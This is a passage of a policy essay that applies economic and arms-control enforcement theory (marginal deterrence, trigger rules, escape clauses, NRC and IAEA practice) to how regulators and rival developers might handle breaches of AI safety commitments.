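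Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, worked out the best penalties when people can choose how harmful an act to commit. They assumed that the enforcer monitors all acts at the same rate but can prosecute and punish them differently depending on how harmful they are. They found that some very minor acts should be legal, and that among less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm. Among more harmful acts, the expected penalty may have to rise by more or less than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment.

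The argument for leniency towards minor breaches depends on how breaches are detected. According to *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992), steeply graded sanctions encourage people who will offend anyway to choose less harmful acts, but the case for them assumes the enforcer is equally likely to catch every act. If the enforcer can target particular acts, the best sanctions are the same for all of them. An audit of test records would be about as likely to catch a late test as a missing one, so the argument for leniency towards late tests holds. It is weaker for breaches that take a separate search to find, such as a secret training run.

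Some evidence suggests that legal systems grade penalties in this way. *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, which used data on US prison sentences and state laws over 50 years, found that sentences rise with the seriousness of the offence and respond to monitoring costs roughly as the theory predicts. This supports the theory as a description of how states punish, but it does not show that leniency towards petty offenders prevents serious crime.

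Changing a rule to allow a minor act goes further than forgiving it, because the act is no longer recorded as a breach. Anthropic did something like this when it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It explained that the old deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests, which is plausible, but a two-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay. Doubling the interval also let a model's abilities go unchecked for three more months, a long time when models are improving quickly.

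### Whether strict standards lower compliance

Tolerating breaches of a strict standard is closely related to setting a less strict one. In 1979 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an agency without the resources to enforce a standard fully should usually choose a less strict one. In *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, Jones (1989) pointed out that they had assumed a lump-sum penalty, which is the same however far a company falls short. She showed that their advice depends on how the penalty varies with the size of the shortfall.

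Suppose ten developers have to test their models, and any developer that breaches the standard expects to pay $5 million. For four of them, the first 20 days of testing cost $1 million and the next 20 days cost $2 million. For the other six, these periods cost $2 million and $6 million.

| Standard | Penalty | What the developers do | Total testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $5 million for any shortfall | All ten comply | 200 days |
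| 40 days | $5 million for any shortfall | Four comply and six do no tests | 160 days |
| 40 days | $125,000 for each missing day | Four test for 40 days and six for 20 | 280 days |

Under the lump-sum penalty, doubling the standard reduces total testing. Six developers would have to spend $8 million to comply, so they pay the $5 million penalty instead and then gain nothing from testing. The penalty in the last row is also $5 million for a developer that does no tests, but it shrinks with each day of testing. The six therefore still do the cheaper half of the required testing, and the strict standard produces more testing than the lenient one.

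An AI regulator that can impose only a fixed fine per violation has a stronger reason to tolerate partial compliance, or to ask for less, than one that can scale its fines to the size of the violation. Where a regulator has the choice, scaling the fine is better than lowering the standard. Small shortfalls also then draw small fines, so the regulator has less need for a separate policy of tolerating them.

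Punishment can also discourage candour. Outsiders would probably never have learned that Anthropic's evaluations were three days late if the company had not checked its own compliance, and a fine would have given it a reason not to check again. Discussing the August disclosures in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but would not have expected the company to reveal them all. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This concern about candour supports the discount for self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell proposed, but it does not support leniency for a developer whose breach is discovered in someone else's audit.

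### Whether most breaches are honest mistakes

How much an enforcer should tolerate also depends on why parties breach. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued in 1993 that states seldom break treaties on purpose. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) summarise their argument before criticising it in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* On this view, most states keep most of their treaties even though other states rarely punish breaches. When states fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that the government cannot control.

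On this view, the parties should treat a breach as a problem to solve together. They can improve how they settle disputes, give technical and financial help, and make everyone's conduct more visible. Visibility deters cheating even without sanctions, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less from cheating. Chayes and Chayes warned that punishing a breach could start a long cycle of retaliation, which would do much more harm than overlooking a minor or "technical" violation. They also doubted that sanctions could be legitimate when only the major powers can impose them unilaterally.

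Anthropic's lapses in 2024 fit this account fairly well. The company attributed two of the four to ambiguous wording. In another, it said its techniques could not predict the required safety margin with confidence, which is a problem of capacity. Fining the company would not have clarified the text or produced a better test.

Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance with treaties was high but disputed the explanation. They compared the research to a school board member's study of wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras in her district make no more mistakes than those in a richer district, even though they rehearse 75% less, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states choose which treaties to sign and may avoid those that would need strong enforcement, so high compliance might mean only that the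 treaties require little of them.

They called the missing variable "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade treaty, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the treaty.

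Downs's later article *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998) reported a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of a set of environmental agreements and the extent of their enforcement. Governments that care strongly about a problem may insist on both, so the correlation does not prove that enforcement made the deeper agreements possible. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that enforcement is almost irrelevant.

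AI commitments vary in depth too. A developer can keep to a schedule of evaluations with little sacrifice, but it could lose its place in the market by keeping a promise to stop developing a model. Anthropic dropped its version of that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky's explanation that the old policy had created enormous pressure to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result, but this is the kind of pressure that Downs and colleagues would expect when a commitment is deep and nobody enforces it.

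The two schools disagree less about minor breaches than about treaties in general. Downs, like Becker, held that a penalty has to outweigh what the violator gains, so a breach that gains little needs only a small penalty. He also recognised that some agreements, such as common procedures for notifying others of a nuclear accident, hardly need enforcement because no party gains by departing from them alone. The same is probably true of a shared format for AI incident reports.

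An enforcer can therefore use the cost of compliance as a clue to motive. A developer that uses the wrong form for a report is probably confused, and help will do more good than a fine. A departure that looks just as small should make the enforcer more suspicious if the promise is expensive to keep.

### The case against tolerance

Developers that know which breaches an enforcer ignores can plan around its tolerance. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to models designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That may reflect a real improvement, and a single result cannot show that xAI was aiming just below the limit. But a company that treats a limit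 as a target has no reason to score much lower, so if a regulator tolerated scores up to 55%, the next model might well score 54%.

An enforcer that expects to overlook minor breaches can make the official limit stricter than it needs to be. If 50% is the most it can accept and it expects to overlook breaches of up to five points, it should set the official limit at 45%. But developers may then ask it to overlook another five points.

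Small breaches can also add up. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail 5% of the time, so an attack gets past all three about once in 8,000 attempts. If minor lapses raise each failure rate to 10%, an attack gets through once in 1,000 attempts, or eight times as often. An enforcer that judged each lapse separately would see only a doubled failure rate. The combined risk can rise even faster if the safeguards share a weakness, as real ones may. In one case, a single setting turned off both Anthropic's filters and its logs.

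Over time, people may stop seeing a deviation as a deviation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called it the normalisation of deviance. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. In 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage and concluded that there was enough safety margin, and flights continued. When later flights brought worse damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable. On January 28, 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed and the Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

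Vaughan argued that the people involved had not knowingly broken the rules. They followed NASA's procedures for accepting a risk, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. If she was right, the threat of punishment would have done little to prevent the accident, because nobody thought they were doing anything punishable. An outsider who compared the latest damage with the original design, rather than with the previous flight, would have had a better chance of preventing the accident.

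Critics have argued that this account is too kind to the managers. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected. Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, saw this as an exercise of power over people who still recognised the danger. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had refused to approve the launch, also put much more of the blame on managers in his later memoir. Another problem is that we study Challenger with hindsight, because it ended in disaster. Organisations accept small deviations all the time, and hardly anyone studies the harmless ones, so we cannot use Challenger to judge how often tolerance ends badly.

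Both accounts suggest that an enforcer should be wary when a deviation shows that a safeguard does not work as its designers expected. Erosion of the O-rings was evidence that NASA did not fully understand the joint. Similarly, if a company's filters stay off for eleven months without anyone noticing, that is evidence that the company does not know its own systems well. Finishing tests three days late does not reveal a comparable problem with a model.

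Loosening a rule can have the same effect as tolerating breaches of it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. It also says the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. That may be true, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

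Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he argues that they should honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it should not count. This suggests that an enforcer should decide what it will tolerate before a case comes up. A grace period that everyone knew about in advance does less damage to a commitment than an exception that a developer negotiates in the week of a release.

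### When a weak rule is worse than none

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, showed that a lenient rule can make AI less safe than having no rule. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and makes it safe to some level. A specialist then adapts the system, perhaps into a medical product, and can make it safer still. The two share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. In the simplest version, the developer earns

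**δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²**

and the specialist earns

**(1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²**

Here β₀ is the level of safety when the developer has finished, β₁ is the final level, r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of the revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company.

Suppose r and both costs equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the final level of safety is 0.50 and each earns about 0.19. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.40, which is below the unregulated level. The developer can then contribute nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference. The developer's earnings rise to 0.20, the specialist's fall to 0.04, and the final level of safety drops to 0.40. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less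 safe.

Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version of the model there is always some weak minimum that backfires, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. It backfires because it binds only the specialist. If the regulator instead requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, the final level of safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it would without regulation. Each was willing to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and binding both companies gives them that assurance.

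The model does not describe tolerance directly, because it assumes penalties so strict that nobody breaches the minimum. It still applies when companies know in advance how far below the official minimum they can go. In the example, requiring the specialist to reach 0.60 would raise the final level of safety to 0.60. If both companies knew that the regulator overlooked breaches down to 0.45, the real minimum would be 0.45, and the product would end up less safe than with no rule.

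Forgiving an occasional, unexpected lapse does not have this effect, because the developer cannot count on forgiveness when deciding how much to invest. The result matters most where a developer sells access to its model and leaves some of the safety work to its customers. A regulator that is lenient with those customers should hold the developer to a separate standard. The result has little bearing on commitments that one company carries out alone, such as a promise to monitor its own training runs.

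### How the US nuclear regulator treats minor violations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants and other users of radioactive material, is lenient about small violations but attaches strict conditions. The table summarises its enforcement policy as of early 2025. In May 2025 the president ordered the agency to rewrite its rules and revise its oversight of reactors, so some details may have changed.

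| Category | Actual or potential consequences | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Severity Level I | Serious | Fine, starting at 100% of the base amount |
| Severity Level II | Significant | Fine, starting at 80% |
| Severity Level III | Moderate | Fine, starting at 50%, which the NRC may waive |
| Severity Level IV | Very small, but more than minor | Record and correction, normally no fine |
| Minor | Minor | Correction, usually with no formal record |

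The NRC can treat a violation as severe even if nobody was hurt, because the categories include potential consequences. An AI regulator with similar categories would probably rank Anthropic's missing filters well above its late evaluations.

For most Level IV violations at a power plant, the NRC issues a non-cited violation. The finding goes on record, but the plant pays no fine and does not have to send a formal reply. In exchange, it must enter the problem in its corrective action programme, an internal system for tracking and fixing faults, and restore compliance within a reasonable time. A plant can lose this treatment if the violation was wilful, or if the same problem came back because the earlier fix was inadequate. Wilfulness can also move a violation to a higher severity level.

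Leniency can extend to Level III violations. The NRC normally waives the fine if the violation was not wilful, the plant has had no other violation of that severity in the past two years or two inspections, and it corrects the problem promptly and thoroughly. A plant with a worse record gets less leniency, as in Harrington's scheme.

For operating reactors, the NRC rates most technical findings by colour instead of severity level. Its analysts estimate how much a problem raised the annual chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red. Green violations normally get the same lenient treatment as Level IV violations, while the other colours bring more inspections. Wilful violations and those that obstruct the regulator, such as giving it false information, still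 receive a severity level. A false record makes every other record from that plant less trustworthy, even though it may add nothing measurable to the chance of an accident.

We can't easily judge how well the system works, because no comparable group of US reactors operates under a different one. Its best-known failure came at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio that the NRC had regarded as a good performer. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years. Staff had repeatedly seen acid deposits and rust and cleaned clogged filters, but treated each as a routine maintenance problem. The NRC later proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest at the time.

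Davis-Besse shows that a system of correction without penalties depends on someone asking whether several small problems have the same cause. A corrective action programme that closes each item separately can produce a tidy record while the underlying fault gets worse. The case does not show that the NRC should have fined plants for rusty deposits.

Inspectors can also be inconsistent in how they separate minor violations from more serious ones. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2013 that the NRC's western region had recorded more than two and a half times as many low-level violations per reactor as its southeastern region. The reasons were unclear. If inspectors in one region were more willing to overlook small problems, a plant's clean record there could reflect their leniency as much as the plant's compliance.

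An AI regulator could copy the NRC's conditions for leniency more easily than its colour-coded risk ratings. Nobody can yet estimate how much a missing filter raises the annual chance of a catastrophe, so the regulator would have to rank breaches by judgement. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at every operating nuclear power plant, where they can see whether the operator has made a promised repair. An AI regulator without that kind of access would often have to take the developer's word that it had corrected a breach, so it should be slower to waive the penalty.

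## How parties enforce an agreement when no court can

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a power plant and keep supervising it. If two governments agree to limit AI development and one suspects the other of cheating, it has no regulator to turn to. Its main option is to stop complying itself, either temporarily or permanently. Rival developers that made promises to each other would be in much the same position.

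Unlike a fine, a suspension deprives both sides of the agreement's benefits. Each side also gets only a noisy signal of the other's conduct, so it will sometimes suspend the agreement over a breach that never happened. To deal with this, the parties can agree in advance on a trigger rule, under which a bad enough signal starts a period of punishment.

### Why parties punish when nobody has cheated

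The theory of trigger rules comes from the study of cartels, groups of companies that agree to produce less and so keep prices high. No court will enforce such an agreement, and each member could earn more by secretly producing extra. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a cartel whose members cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls when someone cheats but also when customers happen to buy less. The cartel works as follows:

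1. The firms agree on a trigger price and restrict their output.
2. They keep restricting it as long as the market price stays at or above the trigger.
3. If the price falls below the trigger, they all compete as if they had no agreement, for a fixed number of periods.
4. They then go back to restricting output, and the same rule applies again.

Let C be a firm's profit in a period of cooperation, N its profit in a price war, f the chance that the price falls below the trigger, β the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one, and T − 1 the length of a price war. The firm's expected profits, discounted to the present, are then

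**N / (1 − β) + (C − N) / (1 − β + f × (β − β^T))**

The first term is what the firm would earn if it never cooperated, and the second is the value of the cartel. A firm that produces a little extra raises its own C but also raises f. The agreement holds if the two effects cancel out at the agreed output, so that no firm gains by producing more.

In that case nobody cheats. The firms know each other's costs and can work out that their rivals are keeping to the agreement, so they know that a low price results from weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because if they overlooked low prices on the grounds that nobody had cheated, a firm that did cheat would lose nothing, and they would all start cheating. Once the price war begins, no firm can gain by restricting its output alone.

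The same reasoning applies to governments. *GATT, Dispute Settlement and Cooperation* (Kovenock and Thursby, 1992) uses a trigger rule to model two countries that keep their tariffs low, and finds that bad luck could set off a period of high tariffs even when neither had cheated. A suspension is therefore poor evidence that somebody broke the agreement, or that the agreement is failing. It is also hard to carry out, because both governments would gain by cancelling it and returning to low tariffs. If they expect to do that, the threat of suspension no longer deters cheating. Kovenock and Thursby suspected that a desire for revenge might lead governments to carry out the suspension anyway.

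Mistaken punishments also affect how much the parties should promise. In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, Porter (1981; journal version 1983) worked out the best trigger price and length of punishment for the members of such a cartel. In general, they should produce more than the amount that would maximise their joint profits in a single period. This lowers their profits while they cooperate, but it also reduces the temptation to cheat, so they can manage with fewer or shorter price wars. The best output rises or stays the same as the number of firms or the noise in demand increases. By the same logic, two states that would ideally halve the pace of AI development might do better to agree on a cut of a third if they cannot monitor each other well.

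### How strong a signal should trigger punishment

Suppose a party gains 1 by cheating for one period, and the parties care about the next period almost as much as this one. Each period, an inspection gives one of three results.

| Result | Chance after cheating | Chance after compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40% | 90% |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 8% |
| Grave | 40% | 2% |

If the parties suspend the agreement after any result that is not clean, cheating raises the chance of a suspension from 10% to 60%. To offset a gain of 1 from cheating, the cheater must lose at least 2 from a suspension, because 0.5 × 2 = 1. A party that complies still has a 10% chance of being suspended by mistake, so it loses an average of 0.2 a period. The parties could instead suspend the agreement only after a grave result.

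| | Suspend after ambiguous or grave results | Suspend after grave results only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm after cheating | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance of an alarm after compliance | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Punishment needed | 2 | About 2.6 |
| Cost of mistaken punishments per period | 0.2 | About 0.05 |

The stricter rule needs a heavier punishment but uses it by mistake so rarely that its total cost is about a quarter as high. In the notation used earlier for fines, where p and w are the chances of punishment for a cheat and an honest party and G is the gain from cheating, the smallest punishment that works is G / (p − w). Mistakes then cost

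**w × G / (p − w) = G / (p/w − 1)**

Png's condition for deterrence depends on the difference between p and w, but the harm from mistakes falls as the ratio of p to w rises. That ratio is 6 under the first rule and 20 under the second. Parties that can make the punishment as heavy as they like should therefore demand strong evidence before punishing.

Parties often can't deter cheating by retaliating only when monitoring results are clear. If a treaty limits the value of retaliation to 2, this stricter rule deters cheating only when the gain is at most 0.38 × 2 = 0.76. To deter cheating for larger gains, the parties also have to retaliate on ambiguous results and accept the extra mistakes.

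A limit on how long a suspension may last can have the opposite effect. Suppose cooperation is worth 0.5 a period to each party. Under the first rule, a suspension has to last nearly seven periods to impose a loss of 2, and the parties spend 40% of their time in suspension. Under the stricter rule, a suspension has to last just under six periods, and the parties spend about 11% of their time in suspension. The heavier punishment takes less time because an agreement with fewer interruptions is worth more, so the parties lose more when it is suspended. A six-period limit would therefore permit the stricter rule and exclude the first.

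Conscience or reputation can also make a rule workable. Kovenock and Thursby assumed that a party loses something by breaking an explicit agreement, whether or not anyone detects the breach. They called this loss international obligation. If the loss is 0.3, cheating gains a party only 0.7. The stricter rule then needs a punishment of about 1.8, which is below the cap of 2.

### Why the best punishments may be all or nothing

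In this example, punishing ambiguous results mildly and grave ones harshly does more harm than punishing only grave ones. If an ambiguous result brings a punishment of 1, a grave one still has to bring a punishment of about 2.3, and the average loss from mistaken punishments is about 0.13 a period instead of 0.05. Ambiguous results are only two and a half times as likely after cheating as after compliance, so punishing them adds little deterrence for the harm it does to honest parties.

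Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, proved that if all the firms in Green and Porter's cartel behave alike, they can get the best possible outcome with just two levels of output, one for cooperation and one for a price war. The price war is harsher than ordinary competition because the firms deliberately overproduce, and its length isn't fixed. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, very low prices during the war make a return to cooperation more likely, which gives each firm a reason to take part in the punishment.

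*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) extends this "bang-bang" property to a wider class of games. After each signal, the players can move to an extreme of what their relationship can sustain, such as full cooperation or the worst credible punishment. The paper also gives conditions under which efficient agreements must work this way.

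The bang-bang result is compatible with milder penalties for minor breaches. It concerns how strongly a signal points to cheating, whereas marginal deterrence concerns how much harm a breach does. An AI agreement could set a small punishment for late reports and a large one for secret training runs, and impose neither on weak evidence. I would be wary of copying the harshest punishments from these models, though, because the models leave out the risk that a deliberate escalation between states gets out of control.

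### What cartels did in practice

The best-known test case is the Joint Executive Committee, an American railroad cartel of the 1880s. Green and Porter thought it fitted their assumptions well. They described a cartel with a 2.5% chance each week of starting a ten-week price war, or about one war a year, and noted that Porter's estimates for the railroads were close to this. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) re-examined the case and found some support for the theory. *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009) found that unexpected shocks in commodity markets set off the cartel's breakdowns, as one would expect if firms punished each other for bad luck.

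All three studies concern the same cartel, so together they provide little independent evidence. The cartel also differed from the model in an important way, because the railroads did not have to rely on prices alone. As Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out, the cartel collected data on each member's market share.

A later cartel shows why members want such data. Producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to keep to a target price. When the price fell, the European firms blamed the American company ADM, which was overproducing but could reply that many others might be to blame. The producers then had a trade association collect each firm's output every month. A firm that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. This punished the firm responsible and compensated the others without a price war. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) found that when sales are public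 but prices are secret, compensation of this kind helps enforce a cartel's agreement, while price wars that punish every firm alike do not.

### Why trade agreements tolerate some breaches

The parties to an agreement may not want to deter every breach. By 2001 governments had brought more than 240 complaints to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Bown (2002) observed that countries often break its rules deliberately even though the system authorises retaliation. (Not everyone agrees that treaty breaches are usually deliberate.)

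In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), George Downs and David Rocke explained this tolerance by uncertainty about domestic politics. A government that signs a trade agreement does not know how hard its industries will press for protection in later years. It may therefore prefer a punishment severe enough to make both sides comply most of the time, but mild enough to bear when that pressure becomes extreme. According to Rosendorff and Milner's summary in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), such uncertainty leads states to choose shorter punishments and accept less cooperation.

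Suppose that, in the earlier example, the gain from a breach rises from 1 to 10 in a rare crisis. To deter a breach even then, the punishment has to be ten times as heavy, so losses from mistakes come to 2 a period under the first rule and about 0.53 under the stricter one. If the agreement is worth only 0.5 a period, both parties would be better off without it. If the harm from a breach in a crisis is bearable, they should use the smaller punishment and expect an occasional breach.

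Rosendorff and Milner proposed a better way to handle such crises. An escape clause lets a country that bears a penalty openly suspend its obligations for a time, then return to the agreement with its reputation intact. The other side accepts this because it may need the clause itself later. Nobody has to enforce the penalty, since a country that avoided it would face retaliation as a cheat. An international body only has to check that the country has borne the penalty and tell the others.

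The payment required to stay in the agreement can't exceed what staying is worth to a government. If staying is worth 8, the government would rather leave for good than pay more than 8.

| Price of escape | Ordinary year (a breach gains 2) | Difficult year (gains 5) | Crisis (gains 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| 4 | Complies | Escapes | Escapes |
| 10 | Complies | Complies | Leaves for good |

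An agreement restrains nobody if the penalty for violating it is too low, and it collapses in the first crisis if the penalty is too high. Schwartz and Sykes similarly argued in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System* that governments added formal sanctions to the trading system in 1995 to reduce the penalty for violations. Under the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), countries had relied on unilateral retaliation and damage to a violator's reputation.

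Countries seem to use an escape clause less when doing so carries a penalty. Those that used GATT's main escape clause had to compensate exporters or face retaliation, and they invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They invoked the antidumping rules, which let them tax unfairly cheap imports without paying compensation, more than 2,000 times between 1970 and about 2001. The escape clause also required stronger proof that imports had caused serious injury, so compensation may explain only part of the difference. Negotiators evidently thought the penalty was too harsh, because the WTO agreement removed the right to retaliate for the first three years that a country uses the clause.

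Noisy monitoring also limits how high the price of using an escape clause can be. Rosendorff and Milner assumed that countries can see each other's breaches, but in the inspection example a party could cheat in secret instead of paying. Under the looser rule, it would expect to lose 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 by cheating, so it would cheat rather than pay more than that to use the clause. Similarly, Kaplow and Shavell's reduced penalty for companies that report their own violations must not exceed the penalty those companies would expect if they stayed silent.

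Most arms control treaties have no escape clauses, although some let a state withdraw after giving notice. Rosendorff and Milner suggested that this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over arms than over trade. Another likely reason is that a country can compensate its trading partners for a year of high tariffs, but after a year of unrestricted weapons building it still has the weapons. AI limits have the same problem, because a model trained during an escape still exists when the escape ends. An escape clause would therefore work better for a duty to delay a release or share test results than for a ban on training.

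Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 in effect contains an escape clause that applies once a competitor has released a comparable model. The trigger is clear because releases are public. But Anthropic faces no penalty for using the clause, and one developer's release could free the others from similar promises all at once.

### How well the models fit AI

Porter's results suggest that it is an advantage that AI has few leading developers and even fewer leading states. Having fewer parties also means fewer false alarms. If each party has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each period, and any alarm suspends the whole agreement, two compliant parties face a 19% chance of suspension each period and five face a 41% chance.

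The parties could avoid much of this by punishing only the one that set off the alarm. Green and Porter ruled that out in their cartel model, where members can respond only by changing their output. That affects the price for every firm, so they could not punish one firm alone even if they suspected it. Parties to an AI agreement have more options. Inspectors of a data centre usually know who owns it, and the other parties could withhold chips or technical cooperation from the owner while keeping the rest of the agreement running. This would also be safer than a general suspension. Customers benefit from a price war between cartel members, but if AI developers punish each other by dropping their safety limits, the public bears the risk.

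Smaller states have little to withhold from a stronger state that breaks an agreement. In *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, Maggi (1999) showed that an institution with no power to punish can help by verifying a breach and informing other countries, which can then put pressure on a strong state that has wronged a weak one. In his basic model this helps only when power is unequal, as it is in AI. He also found that when monitoring is slightly imperfect and imposing sanctions harms outsiders slightly more than it harms the victim, outsiders should use the mildest sanctions that work. A government could block the institution's investigation, but the institution could publicise that too.

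Trigger rules also require the parties to agree on whether an alarm has occurred. In Green and Porter's model, every cartel member sees the same price, but much of the evidence about AI is confidential. A state that suspends cooperation because of secret intelligence may look like a cheat to a partner that hasn't seen it. A joint inspection body that issued one verdict to all parties would reduce this danger.

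Reacting quickly can make cooperation harder to sustain. Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed that cooperation becomes impossible when noisy information arrives continuously, reflects only the parties' combined conduct, and can be acted on almost at once. Each decision then depends on a tiny amount of new evidence, and false alarms wipe out all the gains from cooperating. Fixed review dates would help because several months of monitoring logs provide more evidence than one day's. The result does not cover sudden events such as a break-in, and parties could still use quick, reversible precautions between reviews.

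Rapid technological change is a more serious problem. Green and Porter assumed a stable industry, in which next year's cooperation is worth about as much as this year's. If new technology instead had a 20% chance of making the agreement obsolete each period, and cooperation were worth 0.5 a period, even permanent suspension after the first alarm would deter cheating only for gains of up to about 0.7 under either rule in the example. If the chance of obsolescence were 5%, both rules could deter a gain of 1.

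This weakness is not peculiar to trigger rules. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any equilibrium, however the players share information,

**gain from cheating ≤ √(δ / (1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs)**

Here δ is the weight on the next period, detectability is how much cheating changes the signals, and variance is how much a player's payoff varies from period to period. If δ falls from 0.95 to 0.8, δ / (1 − δ) falls from 19 to 4, so deterring the same gain with the same variance would require nearly five times as much detectability.

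Financial pressure can also make parties more short-sighted. *The JEC Revisited* compares the indebted railroads with express companies that were all creditors and whose cartel had no breakdowns in the same period. Other differences between the industries may explain some of the contrast, but a developer that needs revenue to repay its debts has a similar reason to give less weight to future cooperation.

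A breach might also end the repeated game. A developer or state that cheats could gain such a decisive lead that its rivals can no longer punish it. Let d be the chance of this, and L how much more the lead is worth to the cheater than continued cooperation. The punishment, S, must then satisfy

**(p × (1 − d) − w) × S ≥ G + d × L**

The lead weakens deterrence twice over, by letting some cheats escape punishment and by adding to the prize. In the example, with a 10% chance of a decisive lead, the requirements are:

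| Value of a decisive lead | Punishment needed under the looser rule (maximum 5) | Punishment needed under the stricter rule (maximum 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 25 | 32 |

A party loses the most if the first alarm ends the agreement permanently. Under the looser rule, a false alarm would have ended the agreement after ten periods on average, so the party loses 10 × 0.5 = 5. Under the stricter rule, the agreement would have lasted 50 periods on average, so the party loses 50 × 0.5 = 25. If a decisive lead is worth 20, only the stricter rule can deter cheating. If it is worth 100, neither rule can, and the parties would have to make a secret lead harder to gain, for example by controlling the supply of chips or detecting large training runs before they finish.

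## How arms control decides which violations matter

A trigger rule works only if the parties agree which signals are bad enough to act on. Nuclear inspectors have set numerical thresholds for this, while governments that signed missile treaties mostly left the decision to political judgement.

### Significant quantities and detection goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It plans its inspections around the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear bomb. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

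| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and similar compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the country already has the factories it needs and has tested the other parts of the bomb. They help determine how often inspectors visit. The agency's traditional goals are to detect a diversion within a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for material in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A well-prepared country could therefore turn diverted metal into bomb parts before inspectors were expected to detect the diversion.

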